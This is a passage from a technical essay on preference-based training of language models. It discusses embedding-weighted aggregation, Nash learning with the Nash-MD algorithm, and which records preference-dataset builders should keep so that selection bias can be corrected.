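The weights make the answer stable but not neutral. If A, B and C occupy equal parts of the embedding space, the weighted method ranks B first both before and after the paraphrases. In effect, it replaces the builder's sampling distribution with a uniform one over embeddings, and someone still has to choose the boundaries of that space. Uniform weighting also works against on-policy weighting, which deliberately gives more weight to the kinds of response a model often produces. Responses with similar embeddings can differ greatly in value, as when two mathematical solutions differ by one minus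 sign.

The theory requires many comparisons of each pair of responses, but most preference datasets have only one per pair. Procaccia and colleagues suggest grouping similar responses before comparing them. They don't claim to know how common the problem is in practice.

### Making the policy its own opponent

Nash learning removes the fixed opponents altogether. Munos and colleagues look for the policy $\pi$ that solves

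$$\max_\pi \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \succ \pi'),$$

where $P(\pi \succ \pi')$ is the probability that a response from $\pi$ beats one from $\pi'$. This is a game between two players with the same options. At its equilibrium both can use the same policy, so the opponents are the policy's own responses. The dataset's mix of responses no longer defines success. In the example with paraphrases, the equilibrium is always to answer A, which beats both alternatives head to head, however many versions of C the builder collects.

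If no response beats all the others, the equilibrium is a mixture. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people whose combined preferences form a cycle, in which each of three responses beats the next about two times in three. If the types make up 30.3%, 34.8% and 34.8% of the population, the equilibrium policy gives the responses 34.8%, 34.8% and 30.3% of the time. A policy that maximizes a Bradley-Terry reward would always give the same response, and a tiny shift in the population could change which response that is.

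Their algorithm, Nash-MD, trains the current policy against a blend of itself and the initial policy. They prove that it converges to the equilibrium of a KL-regularized version of the game when the policy can assign any probability to each response. Including the initial policy improves stability, much as mixing in a fixed source reduced the oscillations that Chen and colleagues found in repeated rounds of IPO.

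Nash learning still needs a model that predicts which response would win each comparison. This model depends less on the sampling distribution than a reward model does, but with finite data it may be unreliable on responses unlike those in its training set, so coverage remains a problem. It also learns any distortion in the win rates caused by label-dependent selection.

### What dataset makers would have to record

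Most of these corrections depend on facts that only the dataset's makers know. When the source's probabilities are missing, Xu and colleagues estimate them by fine-tuning a model on the responses, which is a poor substitute for saving them when generating the responses. Other records would make other corrections possible:

| What to record | What it makes possible |
|---|---|
| The model, version and full prompt behind each response, and the response's log probability | Importance weights and doubly robust estimates |
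| Temperature and any rule that excluded unlikely tokens | Correct source probabilities, and a list of what the source could not produce |
| All responses generated for a prompt, and the rule for pairing them | The probability of selecting each pair |
| Every annotator's vote, with an anonymous identifier | Undoing unanimity filters and majority votes, and studying disagreement |
| How annotators were matched with prompts and pairs | Correcting for who saw what |
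| Discarded comparisons, with their labels and the reason for discarding them | Weights for label-dependent selection |
| Each filter's rule, threshold and scores, and whether the same scores set the labels | Checking whether selection was blind |

If a dataset's builders can't release the comparisons they discarded, releasing counts can be enough to correct for a simple filter. In the earlier example, where a builder kept every win by one model but only a quarter of the other's, a later user could calculate the right weights from each model's number of wins before and after filtering.
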